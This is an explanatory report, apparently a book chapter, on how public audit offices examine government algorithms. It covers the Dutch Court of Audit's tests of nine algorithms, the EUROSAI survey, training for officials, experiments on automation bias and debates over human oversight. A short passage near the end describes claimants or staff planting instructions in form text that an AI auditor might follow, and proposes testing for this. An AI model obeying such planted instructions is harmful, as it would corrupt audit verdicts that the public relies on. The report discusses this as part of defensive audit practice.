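GAO's 2026 audits of the IRS and the Pentagon dealt mainly with staffing, inventories and management. The Netherlands Court of Audit, GAO's Dutch counterpart, has also examined individual systems. In 2022 it tested nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and published a verdict on each. The Court defines an algorithm as any set of instructions that a computer follows automatically, and most of the nine were ordinary rule-based software.

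### The audit framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) first needed a standard to audit against, because the government had no basic requirements for algorithms. It developed one with experts from inside and outside government and presented it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the same year that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its framework. The Dutch standard has more than 50 questions on governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management. Ethics is a fifth theme that runs through the other four.

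The table applies some of the questions to the constructed benefit case.

| Theme | Question | What it could uncover in the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Does the body have enough expertise? | Nobody on the staff can check the risk model |
| Model and data | Does the body update the model when the law changes? | The rules engine still runs version 3 |
| Model and data | What checks compare the input with the output? | Claims that enter the system and never come out |
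| Privacy | Has the body assessed the effects on data protection? | Unnecessary personal data in the score |
| IT management | Does the body keep log information and make it accessible? | A log that the reviewer cannot obtain |
| IT management | Do access rights change when staff leave or move? | A former employee who can still edit the threshold |

An auditor can ask any of these questions without knowing how to program, but needs to know the benefit law to judge the answer to the first model question. A department might show a sound procedure for updating thresholds and still have missed the February update.

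### Nine algorithms

For *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested", 2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer chose nine algorithms from the list it had made for its 2021 report and from cases it found through the national ombudsman, a research institute, the press and colleagues who audit the ministries every year. The auditors wanted algorithms in current use that greatly affected people or businesses, covering different policy areas and technical types. They also picked the ones they thought most likely to have problems, so the results are weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general.

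Each body had to explain how it limited each risk and support its explanation with documents. The auditors also held interviews and observed what staff showed them. At least two auditors then rated each *control*, meaning a safeguard such as a limit on who may change the code, as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective control left a high risk unless other measures or the context reduced it, and one high risk on an important point was enough to fail the algorithm. The auditors sent their findings to the body, considered its reply and any new documents, and decided the verdicts as a whole team so that they judged all nine algorithms consistently.

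| Body | What the algorithm does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence office | Helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met the requirements |
| Fine collection agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Met the requirements |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they should check | Met the requirements |
| Enterprise agency | Scores the risk of applications for Covid business support | Failed, mainly on IT management |
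| Benefits department | Assesses claims for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses claims for the state pension | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed on several points |
| Identity data office | Judges the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several points |
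| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several points |

The three algorithms that passed were technically simple. The two complex ones, the photograph checker and the police's learning system, failed, but so did four simple ones.

The six bodies that failed were the same six whose basic IT management fell short. They could not tell whether only the staff who needed to could access or change the data and the algorithm. An auditor who checked only IT management would therefore have divided the nine bodies the same way. For years, the Court had checked such controls in its annual audits and found them inadequate across central government.

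However, that auditor would have missed some of the more serious problems. The identity data office had outsourced the development and upkeep of its photograph checker under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. It could not verify that the software still worked properly, and did not know which characteristics the software used. If the checker had rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often, the office could not have noticed. The Court found no evidence that this happened, but nobody could rule it out.

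Most of the bodies did not check for bias, and the Court noted that they did not routinely have the expertise to do so. It also found that bodies processing large numbers of cases often took the absence of error messages as proof that every case had gone through correctly. A claim that silently drops out produces no error message, but comparing what went in with what came out would reveal it, much as the telephone list revealed the forgotten call in the benefit case.

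### What the auditors could see

The Netherlands Court of Audit is independent of the government and has special audit powers, according to its *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024). In 2022 its auditors saw the models in use and could explain in broad terms how they worked, so the algorithms were seldom "black boxes" to them. Suppliers were often the obstacle, because a body that had outsourced its algorithm sometimes gave the auditors no information about the IT controls or could not show that they worked. Access to a department's files does not help much if the department never obtained the records.

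The evidence came from documents, interviews and observation, and the published method does not include rerunning the algorithms. A pass therefore means that the audited body was managing the risks, not that its decisions were right. Robodebt might have done fairly well on many of these questions, since the department had a clear purpose and approved rules.

The published report does not list the team's professions. In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, two members of the Court's staff, call a multidisciplinary team an important prerequisite because no single field gives a complete view. They found that weak governance tended to come with weaknesses in other areas. For example, a body that does not monitor an algorithm's performance usually cannot prove that it has dealt with risks in the model either.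 They also advise taking time to explain the framework to the IT administrators who have to answer the questions.

### After the verdicts

The Court can recommend changes but, like GAO, cannot order them. The state secretary for digitalisation asked the ministries to have their own information and privacy officers judge whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the audited bodies fixed the problems, and she was satisfied with the answers. Several of the bodies rejected some or all of the findings. The Court called the reactions of the police and the migration directorate worrying and wanted the responsible minister to step in.

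Since 2022 the Court has included algorithms in its annual audits. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that the audited organisations now give privacy a higher priority and have greatly improved their documentation. This is the auditors' own account and includes no before-and-after figures, but it is plausible because organisations that expect another audit have a reason to keep their records in order. Some will struggle to do so. One organisation had more than fifty data protection assessments to finish and only a small team to write them.

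The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) moved from examining single algorithms to counting AI systems across central government in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). It asked 70 organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the past five years, and interviewed 11 of them in more depth. All 70 replied. Of the 433 systems they listed, 120 were in use, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

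The organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use were performing as expected. They reported that they had weighed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems in use or on trial, had not done so for 81, and did not know whether they had for the other 74. Only 22 of the 433 systems were in the government's public register of algorithms, although not all of them had to be registered.

The organisations rated 30 systems as high-risk under the EU AI Act and 155 as minimal-risk. The Court pointed out that they have an incentive to choose a low category, since it spares them the strict requirements. It did not check the classifications or whether the lists were complete, so an auditor could start by checking a random sample of the 155. The 83 purchased systems among the 287 also need attention, because one organisation feared acquiring AI from suppliers without realising it, as the IRS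 had done with its identity checks.

### A guide for machine learning

The Dutch framework covers both simple and complex software. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a guide that the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain first published in 2020, focuses on systems that learn from data. It covers project management, data, model development and the model's use in production, followed by issues such as fairness and explainability.

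According to the guide, the skills auditors need depend on the depth of the audit. An auditor who understands the principles of machine learning can do a basic audit from the documentation if the audited body has recorded its own tests thoroughly. Reviewing code or repeating tests requires someone who knows the programming languages and software. Large models may also need more computing power than an audit office owns, so someone on the team must understand cloud services.

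For a basic audit, the auditor needs documents that include the system's purpose, the reasons for choosing the model, a description of the data and the test results. To repeat the tests, the auditor also needs the model itself, the test data and the software versions.

### Twelve governments and 92 questions

An office can also assess whether its government is ready for AI before examining any particular system. In a parallel audit, several national offices ask their own governments the same questions and combine the answers. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on one that ran from May 2024 to December 2025 under EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices. Israel's office coordinated it, and the offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland also took part. They asked more than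 92 questions on nine topics.

| Topic | Main finding |
|---|---|
| National strategy | Some governments had approved an AI strategy; others relied on broader digital plans or drafts |
| Budget | Fewer than half reported a clearly defined AI budget |
| Rules and guidelines | All had a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines |
| Infrastructure | Every country depended on outside providers |
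| Information security | Not all reported mandatory security protocols or privacy policies for AI |
| Data | All had a policy on sharing data, but legal and technical barriers remained |
| Government projects | Governments measured efficiency more often than service quality or risk |
| Staff | Every country was short of AI experts, and many lacked researchers |
| Language technology | Most countries relied wholly or partly on outside developers |

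The third row matters most for oversight. A body with responsibility but no practical guidelines is in much the same position as New York's consumer agency was with hiring tools. The auditors also found that ethical commitments often remained general principles that nobody could test.

Many governments, but not all, had begun to train their staff in AI. The auditors warned that losing people in key oversight posts could make governments more dependent on outside providers. They recommended training suited to each role, centres of expertise and better efforts to keep oversight staff.

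Every country reported a shortage of experts, so these reports cannot show which governments are worst off. To compare them, an audit would need figures such as the number of vacancies and how long they stay open, or a test of what existing staff can do. The reported shortage concerns governments as a whole. The 12 audit offices did not measure their own ability to audit an algorithm, although EUROSAI's president wrote in the foreword that they need the skills and tools to do so.

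### Auditors who use AI

Audit offices also use AI in their own work, which is different from auditing other people's AI. The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* covers this use, drawing on consultations with 15 institutions in 14 countries and the EU. The institutions were trying out AI to detect anomalies, process documents, manage knowledge and predict risks. Most of this work was at an early stage, and they had difficulty turning pilots into everyday tools. The OECD lists limited in-house technical expertise, fragmented data systems and rules that are still developing among the main obstacles.

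An audit office that can search a million invoices with a language model may still be unable to judge a benefits department's risk model. Searching invoices requires a tool that works on the office's own files, while judging the risk model requires access to the department's system, knowledge of the law that the system applies, and enough independence to publish an unwelcome answer. Both tasks need the same few data scientists, so a push to modernise an office's own work could leave it with less time for algorithm audits.

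Using AI to select files can also change what auditors can conclude. If they find no faults in 59 randomly chosen benefit files, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 5%. If a model picks the 59 most suspicious files instead, they will probably find more faults, but finding none would not support the same conclusion, because the model may miss the kind of fault that matters. The office can solve this by adding a random sample to the model's selection.

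### Specialists, mixed teams and hired experts

An office with its own data scientists can follow a system over several years and start an audit without first negotiating a contract. In-house data scientists also learn how government works and have no other clients, but they are hard to recruit and keep. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of American graduates who had specialised in AI chose government jobs. One or two specialists in a large office may also work alone, with nobody able to check their conclusions.

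The French audit court has tried to build the capacity to audit algorithms. According to EUROSAI's *The innovation ecosystem* (2026), it set up a digital and data department in 2022, widened its recruitment criteria that April to attract data scientists and engineers, and formed partnerships with universities and research institutes. The account comes from the court's own secretary general and does not cover how many specialists the court hired or whether its audits of algorithms improved.

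Consultants make sense for skills an audit office rarely needs. As an invented example, suppose an employed data scientist costs €110,000 a year and a consultant costs €1,100 a day. The consultant is cheaper for fewer than 100 days a year. If each audit needs 25 days of specialist work, the office should use a consultant for three audits a year and an employee for five. The break-even point is lower if the employee can spend the remaining days on the office's own tools.

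When an audit office hires outside experts, their independence may matter more than their daily rate. The firms that know government AI best often sell it or advise the departments that buy it, and an expert who hopes for a contract from the benefits department next year has a reason to go easy on that department. An office can require experts to declare their clients and bar them from working for the audited body for a time, but this leaves even fewer experts to choose from. Outside experts also take their knowledge with them when the contract ends. The Dutch framework warns public bodies about depending on them for this reason, and the same risk applies to audit offices.

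Mixed teams are the usual answer, and the Dutch experience supports them, though nobody has compared a mixed team with another kind on the same algorithm. The mixed teams in the American bankruptcy experiment showed that putting a lawyer and a programmer together is not enough. Dutch auditors have at least two people rate each algorithm and then discuss all the ratings as a team, which gives colleagues a chance to notice what one of them has missed.

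Most offices would probably do best with a team that has at least one permanent member who understands machine learning and brings in outside experts for unusual systems. Without that member, the office cannot write a good assignment for a consultant or tell whether the consultant has carried it out.

### Small offices

Smaller offices could do much of what the Dutch auditors did, because so much of the work was reading documents and asking questions. An office with no data scientist could check who has access to an algorithm, whether the supplier's contract allows inspection and whether anyone has assessed the privacy risks. Its auditors may already know how to examine IT controls. The framework is free to use, but it draws partly on Dutch security rules, so an office abroad has to replace those with its own country's. An office outside the EU would also have to adapt most of the privacy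 questions.

Testing a learning system for bias is harder for other offices to copy. It requires data on how the system treats different groups and someone who can analyse them, and a small office may need that analyst too rarely to justify a permanent post. Neighbouring offices could share a specialist, although the law may not let a foreign official see confidential files. They could still share test methods and have each office's own staff run them.

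The parallel audit offers some evidence of what small countries can do together. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and North Macedonia, each with fewer than three million people, all produced national reports for it. The reports covered how governments introduce and manage AI, so they do not show that these offices could test a model. The French secretary general, Didier Martin, bases his advice on an audit office's experience rather than its size. He suggests that young offices start by publishing more of their work and giving citizens ways to take part, and leave in-house AI tools to more mature offices. An office following this advice could still audit a simple algorithm early on, starting with the list of people who can change it.

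## Training programmes and what has been measured

Many courses are now available to audit offices that want their staff to check algorithms, but most teach people to use AI tools or explain the law on AI. Evaluations tend to measure how much participants produce afterwards or how much they think they have learned, and neither is a good measure of whether they would notice a wrong decision.

### What the courses teach

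Any public servant in Brazil's Federal District can take a 20-hour AI course at the government's training school. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, describes the course, which he designed and teaches. Its five four-hour, in-person classes cover the basics of AI, writing prompts, the main commercial platforms, risks and ethics, and uses in public service. Students practise in a computer lab and receive a certificate. After trying formats of 12, 16 and 20 hours, Gomes concluded that longer courses conflict with people's daily work and lead more of them to drop out. The course uses only free versions of AI tools, so departments don't need to buy licences.

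ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, and they pay several hundred dollars to sit a multiple-choice exam. The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's data protection authorities work together, published two training curricula in 2025, one for lawyers and data protection officers and one for technical staff. Both are free, but the Board does not teach them itself.

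Researchers have tested people who went through two AI training programmes for other professions. The US Military Academy at West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*. Doctors in Pakistan took a 20-hour AI literacy course before joining the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

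| Programme | Audience | Length | Main content | Log reading or rule testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal District course | Public servants | 20 hours | Using AI tools, with one class on risks | None |
| ISACA credential | Qualified auditors | Self-paced study | AI governance, operations and audit methods | Knowledge about controls and evidence, but no practical test on real files |
| European Data Protection Board curricula | Lawyers; technical staff | Up to the teacher | Data protection law for AI; secure AI systems | Useful background |
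| West Point | All cadets | Spread over the degree | Working with AI, its uses and limits | Not in the common training |
| Doctors' course | Qualified doctors | 20 hours | What language models can do, prompts, judging their output | None, but it covers checking AI output |

None of these is a course in comparing a coded rule with a statute, the check that Robodebt needed. An office that wanted one would have to build it itself, perhaps from its own old cases.

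Outsiders often cannot tell what training officials receive. In November 2025 Canada released a public register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal bodies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry and found that training requirements were "rarely articulated", even though many of the systems expect staff to set thresholds, interpret probabilities or validate AI output. Departments may train people without mentioning it in the register, so the finding does not show whether staff are trained. The register's fields include the developer, the data sources and the intended results. A field for training would be easy to add, and without one an auditor has to ask each body separately.

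Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff in mid-2025 and list poor workforce readiness among five obstacles to responsible AI. Interviewees also said that staff at British councils secretly pasted case notes into public chatbots. One said a council had well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. A caseworker who drafts a decision this way probably leaves no trace of the chatbot in the council's records, so an auditor would miss it.

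### Two offices in Brazil

Gomes reports on two internal control offices whose staff took his course. One handles disciplinary cases in the health department, where many of the staff had trained in health rather than law. The other checks contracts and spending in the economic development department. After the course, both offices built custom chatbots loaded with the relevant legislation and used them to help draft documents. Staff removed names and case numbers from anything they typed in, and a person reviewed every document before it went out.

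| Measure | Health, 2023 | Health, 2024 (with AI) | Economic development, 2024 | Economic development, 2025 (with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 17.9 days | 14.7 days | 34 days | 17 days |
| Cases processed | 1,752 | 1,581 | 256 | 336 |
| Technical reports | – | – | 66 | 122 |

The study has no control group. Gomes discloses that he taught the course, managed both offices and signed the first office's results report. He also acknowledges that new management and reorganised workflows coincided with the training, so he cannot separate their effects.

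The figures suggest two further reasons for caution. The health office had about 10% fewer cases in the year it became faster. The economic development office had a weak 2024, averaging 5.5 technical reports a month against 6.8 in 2023, so its 2025 total is 85% higher than in 2024 but only about 50% higher than in 2023. That is still a large increase, and some of it may well be due to the course.

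These measures cover productivity, but they don't show how many errors the reviewers found or missed in the AI's drafts. According to the health office's report, nobody reported any AI-related problems, which could mean that there were none or that nobody spotted them. Reviewers could have recorded each correction they made, and a colleague could have checked a sample of the finished reports from scratch.

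Self-assessment is no better as a measure. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people took a short interactive lesson in which they played a language model in training, and 133 others did not. Those who took the lesson then rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 points against 51.4. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The study was about resisting persuasion, and higher self-rated AI literacy is not evidence that someone can find a mistake in a benefit decision.

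### When the advice is wrong

The trial in Pakistan directly tested how trained people handled wrong advice. Forty-four doctors who had all completed the 20-hour course had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the AI.

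The doctors who received the faulty suggestions scored 73.3% for their reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points per case. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse. But even after 20 hours of training that included judging AI output, faulty suggestions lowered the doctors' scores substantially.

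Kahn and colleagues compared two groups with different training: 236 West Point cadets, and 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had some university education. The cadets did the task in May 2025 and the comparison group in 2022. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which the researchers described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

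On the easier pictures, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials.

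Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. Cadets also differ from other young people in ways besides training, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They scored higher on AI knowledge and experience, but in the statistical model those scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. This is some evidence against the idea that general AI literacy protected them.

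Job experience seems to make people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but many experienced people still do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller gap in education. When a bare AI label was wrong, tutors followed it 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%.

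Experiments with online workers may overstate automation bias among officials. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work. Several of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the answer and good reason to hurry.

The largest experiment with public officials supports this up to a point. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three experiments, one of them with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, that found no sign of automation bias. This may be partly because the Netherlands had just been through a scandal over childcare benefits in which officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert,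 so the civil servants may have trusted both sources equally and made mistakes with both.

No experiment described here randomly assigned officials to training or no training and then showed both groups wrong recommendations. A government could run one at modest cost by training a random half of its caseworkers first and testing everybody before the other half starts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18% to 8% in the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, each group would need to judge about 180 wrong recommendations. That would take 18 caseworkers per group if each judged ten, but 40 per group would be safer because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

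### Explanations, effort and accountability

Designers often add explanations to a recommendation so that people can judge it for themselves. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how much the display showed, with AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, but two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Their decisions were therefore right in at most 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

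| Display condition | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| C4 | 77.4% | 35.4% |

The richer displays changed how often people agreed with the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad. The fall in the last column was too uncertain to count as an effect. An agency that judged these displays by the accuracy of final decisions would prefer C4, although people using it caught no more errors.

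The effect of an explanation also depends on its format and on the reader's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience were most vulnerable to written explanations, and switched to a wrong suggestion in 73.3% of such cases. For people with AI experience, bar charts misled most often, in 59.0% of cases. Explanations with a narrower purpose may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions in an experiment on parole. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that concluded that the best designs make people verify the AI's output independently.

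Effort has a more predictable effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions that carried an AI label. They corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Many office systems also make it more work to correct a suggestion than to accept it. If caseworker K could approve a suspension with one click but had to fill in a form to reject it, the screen encouraged approval. Requiring a short reason for both choices would remove that difference, provided the system did not accept a blank.

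The same report says that over-reliance appears to vary with accountability, but accountability can raise it as well as lower it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of job or loan applicants, and their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed. Some worked without AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

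The researchers warned the third group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Participants were still as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and the generic AI shifted their choices against women. They did not always follow either AI, and even when one applicant had a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Participants were paid for accurate predictions, not fairness, and most would have earned more by always following the AI.

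In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for feedback on whether past decisions had been right and for guidance on when to override the AI. Managers would have to provide both, because caseworkers cannot learn from a course how their recent decisions turned out.

### The argument that human oversight gives false comfort

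In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that requiring a person to approve each decision can therefore do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency and the supplier blame that person. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start.

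The constructed benefit case and the experiment with 1,411 professionals both fit this argument. In the benefit case, the department could say that caseworker K approved the suspension, even though the rules engine was running an outdated rule. In its January 2025 summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025), a team at the European Commission, wrote that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

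One argument is that oversight can work in the right conditions. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care. They could ignore the score but looked at it in at least 73% of these decisions.

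Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated the same share of families. The workers did not simply investigate the highest-scoring cases. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score led them to pay attention to things it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Racial and other gaps in harm appeared to halve, but the estimates were not statistically significant.

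The workers had advantages over K because they discussed each case as a group, had information the algorithm did not use, and knew what went into the score. The trial measured the results of the whole arrangement and did not plant wrong scores, so it cannot show how many errors the teams would catch. It is hard to read as a refutation of Green's argument, because it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce in advance. It does refute the stronger claim that human discretion over an algorithm never helps.

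Others accept much of Green's evidence but want to redesign oversight rather than abandon it. The legal scholar Johann Laux has proposed building distrust of the overseers into the institution, for example by having several people decide together and limiting how long anyone holds the role. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions, including overrides, because people also override fair systems to suit their own preferences. The child protection trial supports group decisions, though it did not compare teams with individuals.

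A training certificate should not count as proof that oversight works. A department could instead test oversight by adding a few known errors to its caseworkers' queue each month, with safeguards so that no real claimant is affected, and publishing the share they catch.

### Letting AI read the records

If people are so easily misled, one could argue that AI should do the checking and that training auditors to do it by hand is a waste of money. A current language model with the six-entry log, the register of rule versions, the regulations and the staff manual would very probably find all three faults in the constructed case within a minute. It could also write and run the tests for version 3 of the suspension rule.

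No study found so far measures how well models find errors in real government decision files, but there is some evidence from related tasks. In the trial of automated compliance checks on a company chatbot, software cut the audit time by three-quarters. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to American food assistance, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) bases its case for savings in the same programme on a simulation.

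There is also evidence that one AI can help people catch another's mistakes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on the average rating from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so it is unclear how much the traffic light contributed.

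Using a model to screen files could save auditors a lot of time. Suppose a department handles 200,000 renewals a year and 1% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. An auditor who reads 299 random files at 20 minutes each spends about 100 hours and finds about three errors. If a model reads every file, catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, it flags 5,760 files, of which 1,800 are faulty. An auditor who reads 299 of the flagged files at random would then find about 93 errors in the same 100 hours.

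| | Faulty files | Sound files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 1,800 | 3,960 | 5,760 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 194,040 | 194,240 |

Reading all the flagged files would take 1,920 hours, more than a year's work for one person, but it would uncover 1,800 errors, or about one hour per error instead of 33 hours. Many errors would share a cause, such as an outdated threshold, so the auditor could confirm the cause on a few files and have a program list the other affected files.

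Learning what the model missed is much harder. Only about one in a thousand of the unflagged files is faulty, so an auditor would need to read roughly 2,900 of them, nearly 1,000 hours' work, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty file. The 90% in this example is also an assumption, and a real department would have to measure it.

Planting errors takes less work. If the model finds all 59 planted errors of one kind, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of errors like them. Somebody who knows the benefit law and understands the log has to invent realistic errors, including some that a programmer wouldn't recognise, such as income taken from the wrong three months. The skills set out for the constructed case are therefore still necessary, although fewer people may need them.

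An auditor who uses a model must also be able to check the material the model was given. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes explaining a system from being able to audit it, which requires documentation, traceable data and access to logs. An audit done with a model requires these as much as one done by a person. If the department hands over an incomplete log or last year's regulations, the model may produce a confidently worded report based on them, so the auditor still has to get outside records, such as the telephone company's list of calls.

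The auditor should know whether the model that checks the decisions is related to the one that helped make them, because related models may miss the same errors. Free text in forms is another risk, since a claimant or an employee could write an instruction there that the AI might follow. An auditor can test for this without programming by putting such an instruction in a test file and seeing whether the verdict changes.

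The experiments on wrong advice apply to auditors as well, who may agree with the model's verdict for the same reasons the radiologists did if they see it first. An auditor could judge a random sample of files before opening the model's report, then compare the verdicts. This would take some of the time the model saved, but it would keep the auditor in practice, and each disagreement would mean that either the auditor or the model had misread the file.
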